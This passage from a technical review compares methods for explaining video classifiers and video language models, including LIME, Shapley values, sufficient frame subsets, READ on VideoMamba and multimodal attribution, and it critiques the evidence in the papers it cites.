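LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on every network. It also beat Grad-CAM and a related method on the two networks where those could run. The insertion and deletion tests used the same kind of blur as the six removal methods, which may have given the removal methods an advantage over methods that don't mask anything. The comparison doesn't include random rankings, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the weaker methods were.

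LIME outperformed Kernel SHAP even though both had the same regions, fill and budget. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that Kernel SHAP's copies with more than half of the regions hidden gave noisy outputs. Kernel SHAP may also have needed more copies, since 1,000 is only five per region.

Hiding or showing one region at a time ranked the regions poorly. When a single supervoxel is hidden, other frames usually supply the missing information, and a single supervoxel left visible in a blurred clip may not resemble anything the network has learned to recognize. The results can still supplement a region's Shapley value, but they cannot replace a ranking.

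The last column compares the maps with human annotations on UCF101. The highest value was 53% (16 of 30 clips), for the sliding block on TPN, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The average overlap between the maps and the annotated boxes was below 20% for every method. These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods marked the wicket, which lies outside the box but is good evidence of cricket.

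RISE did far better than LIME on another measure, average drop. The test blurs lower-scoring parts of the clip more strongly, then records how far the prediction falls. A map with high scores almost everywhere causes very little blurring, so it can do well even if its scores don't distinguish the important parts. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also suspect that the measure favours maps that lead to less blurring.

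### How near-duplicate frames dilute scores

Near-identical frames split credit just as copies of a watermark do. In a constructed 16-frame clip, a guitar is visible in 12 nearly identical frames, and including one or more of them adds a total of 0.6 to the output for "playing guitar". One other frame shows the hand striking the strings and adds 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.05 for each guitar frame and 0.3 for the frame with the hand, so the guitar looks unimportant unless the reader adds up its 12 scores.

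Sampling the same action at twice the frame rate would make this worse. There would be 24 guitar frames, each with an attribution of 0.025, although the model would still use the guitar in the same way.

The diluted scores are also harder to estimate. In each random order, whichever guitar frame appears first gets the full 0.6 and the other 11 get nothing. After ten orders, the typical error in a guitar frame's score is 0.052, slightly more than the score itself, and at least two of the 12 frames still have a score of exactly zero. The map then shows large chance differences between frames that look alike, and a reader might look for an explanation in the pictures.

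Giving the 12 frames one joint score would solve this, but similar frames aren't always interchangeable. Two frames of a hand near a cup may differ by only a few pixels, and that difference can show whether the cup is moving.

### Sufficient Frame Subsets

Wijayasingha's method avoids dividing the credit by looking for a few frames that preserve the prediction on their own. It applies Carter and colleagues' backward search to whole frames. A set S of frames counts as sufficient if

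[ f(full clip) − f(S) ] / f(full clip) ≤ τ

where f is the probability of the predicted label. With τ = 0.1, the probability may fall by at most a tenth of its original value.

The search replaces each hidden frame with the closest visible frame before it, or the closest one after it if there is none before. A subset with frames 3 and 9 becomes a 16-frame clip in which frame 3 fills positions 1 to 8 and frame 9 fills the rest. This works well for actions with a clear before and after. In one clip of something bending until it breaks, a frame of the intact match and a frame of the broken one were enough for V-JEPA 2.

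Analysing a 16-frame clip takes 135 model runs, which is the cost of ranking the frames once (16 + 15 + … + 2). Wijayasingha tested the rankings with insertion scores:

| Ranking of frames | MC3-18, UCF101 | R3D-18, UCF101 | V-JEPA 2, Something-Something v2 | TimeSformer, Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward search | 0.764 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.657 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.591 | 0.477 |
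| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.657 | 0.555 | 0.573 | 0.463 |
| Random order | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.460 |

The backward search has an advantage in this test because adding frames in reverse order of removal recreates the sets of visible frames that the search chose for their high outputs. Its lead shows that small sets of frames can preserve a prediction well, but not that the other methods misjudged each frame's average effect.

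The Shapley results are suspicious because they differ from random order by less than 0.003 for all four networks, although the search shows that some frames are much more useful than others. Dilution could weaken a Shapley ranking, but it probably wouldn't remove all the useful information in every case. Wijayasingha doesn't state how many random orders the estimates used, and too few would produce this result. The TimeSformer model takes only eight frames, so 256 runs per clip would give exact Shapley values and show whether this was the cause for that model. Until someone does this, the table isn't good evidence against Shapley values.

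Other parts of this single-author preprint also need checking. The table on how well the subsets preserve predictions has identical rows for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, so at least one row must be wrong, and I would give that table no weight. The average subset sizes for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 are also identical at every threshold. The average sizes for the other two models don't have this problem. MC3-18 needed an average of 1.1 of its 16 frames on UCF101, and TimeSformer needed 2.8 of 8 on Something-Something v2. This action classifier, MC3-18, therefore keeps most of its predictions when the video is a single frozen frame.

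The subsets can also help explain mistakes. In one clip, a person pretends to put something into a backpack, and V-JEPA 2 predicted that they were stuffing it in. The subsets for this wrong label came mainly from the early frames. A subset for the correct label included frame 11, in which the person takes the object out, and showing only that subset raised the probability of the correct label from 0.09 to 0.91. But the fill may have contributed to this increase, because using a late frame to replace the hidden frames that follow keeps it on screen longer than in the original video.

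### READ and the case for additive scores

Some networks, such as VideoMamba, add up evidence over time as part of their own calculation, which gives additive scores a more natural basis. VideoMamba cuts each frame into 196 patches, called tokens, and processes them one after another while updating a running state. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses these updates to trace the state back to the tokens.

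At step s, the network keeps part of the old state and adds something from the new token:

h_s = a_s × h_(s−1) + b_s

The real state is a long list of numbers, and a_s and b_s depend on the input. Once the clip has gone through the network they are fixed, so the state at the last step T is exactly a sum with one term per token:

h_T = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T, with q_s = a_T × a_(T−1) × … × a_(s+1) × b_s

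In a constructed example with three tokens, b is 2, 1 and 4, and the state keeps half its value at each step. The tokens contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 4, which add up to the final state of 5. This calculation uses no masked copies, fill or surrogate.

The sum is exact for this clip, but, like FaCT's contributions, it doesn't predict the effect of removing a token, because a_s and b_s would change with the input.

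READ only approximates the step from the state to the class score. VideoMamba has 24 or 32 such layers, called blocks, depending on its size, and later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. READ ignores this transformation and treats each block's output as if it went straight to the classifier. It multiplies the contributions by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the change the block makes, much as Integrated Gradients averages over a path. READ then keeps only the 96 most influential channels in each block and reduces the scores of tokens whose contributions cancel. The finished map therefore lacks completeness, even though it started from an exact sum.

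Trędowicz and colleagues measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. These are the results for the small VideoMamba model, first for ranking whole frames and then for ranking all patches in all frames together:

| Method | Frames: Something-Something v2 | Frames: Kinetics-400 | Frames: COIN | Patches: Something-Something v2 | Patches: Kinetics-400 | Patches: COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
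| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |

COIN contains instructional videos in which annotators marked the start and end of each step. MambaLRP passes the class score backwards through the network and also gives each token one score. It ranked patches better than READ on all three datasets, while READ ranked frames better on two of them. Both did far better than random, so one score per token can rank frames and patches usefully.

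READ's clearest advantage is its smaller bias towards the first frame. VideoMamba reads the clip backwards in one of its two scans, so the first frame enters just before the classifier reads the state, and its contribution has faded the least. On 300 Kinetics-400 clips, MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of cases and READ in 28%, where chance would be about 6%. READ was close to chance on the other two datasets. A developer can check any method for this kind of bias by explaining clips of pure noise and looking for a trend over the frames.

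READ is also fast. On the largest of the three models, a map took 0.16 seconds and an ordinary prediction took 0.037 seconds, so predictions for 1,000 masked copies would take about 37 seconds at the same rate. A slightly slower version of READ used only 0.06 GB more memory than the prediction. But the method requires access to the network's internals, and Trędowicz and colleagues tested it only on VideoMamba classifiers.

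### Concepts that follow an object

A concept can follow an object as it moves, so one concept may cover what a grid needs eight blocks to cover. In 2024, Kowal and colleagues introduced VTCD in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, which they describe as the first algorithm for finding concepts in video transformers without a prepared list. They applied it to several models with different training objectives and looked for shared concepts. The models' early layers shared a set of patterns for position and time, while later layers had concepts that tracked objects.

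This suggests better units for the ball example, because a tracking concept would give the ball a single score however far it travels. But that score alone would not show which moment mattered, and it would still need the checks from the previous section, such as whether the scores reproduce the output.

*An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) tested models by blocking selected attention links, the connections through which tokens exchange information. The models relied more on links from the text to the video than on links among the video tokens, and they extracted video information mainly in early layers. For these models, a map of the video alone would therefore leave out the wording of the question, which is an important influence.

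### Explaining answers about a video

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) included the text by treating each frame and each word as a region. They replaced hidden frames with zeros and hidden words with blank space, and estimated Shapley values for six video language models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They then calculated the shares of the total absolute score that belong to the video, the question and the answer options, and made the same comparison using the average per frame or word.

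The two summaries can differ greatly. In a constructed example, 128 frames score 0.01 each, 20 question words 0.05 each and 30 answer words 0.04 each. The video's share is 37% if we add up the scores, but 10% if we compare the average score per frame or word. Pollard and Wray found that the video's share of the total was low for five of the six models and that, in the models that take many frames, single frames counted for much less than single words.

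They conclude that the models underuse video. That may be right, but near-duplicate frames would also lower the average score per frame in a model that used the video well. The video's share of the total can instead be too high, because estimation errors don't cancel in a sum of absolute values, so many frames with a true score of zero can still add up to a large share. VideoLLaMA3, the exception among the six models, used up to 180 frames, more than any other. Hiding the entire video and counting how many answers change would test the conclusion without either problem.

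Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and Why*, explain a video language model that describes faces. Their method uses gradients to find the most important frame, and attention weights to find the most important patches in it. It then blurs that frame or those patches and checks whether the answer changes. Blurring the chosen frame changed the answer 1.28 to 1.76 times as often as blurring a random one, and the ratio for patches was 1.44 to 1.93. These ratios support the method's choice of frames and patches, but they don't show how much the answers depended on them, because a ratio of 1.5 could mean that answers changed in 3% of cases against 2%, or in 60% against 40%.

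Some models cite their own evidence. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small video language models to write out their reasoning and give a time span and a box in the picture for each step. To test whether the answers depended on these boxes, they blacked them out and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames:

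| What they blacked out | Correct answers that became wrong | Same-size boxes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER (simulated collisions) | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, NExT-QA (real videos) | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Cited object in every frame, NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On the real videos, hiding the cited boxes made almost no difference, even though an object detector confirmed that the boxes usually contained the right object. A citation covered about two of the 16 frames, while the object stayed visible in 14. The training examples had also cited only about two frames, so Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not find the result surprising. When they hid the object in every frame, almost twice as many answers changed as in the control.

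Regions that span the whole clip work best for testing whether a model needs an object at all, though they can't show when the object mattered. To test a particular moment, such as whether the object leaving the backpack affected the model's output, the developer should hide only those frames and repeat the test with a second fill.
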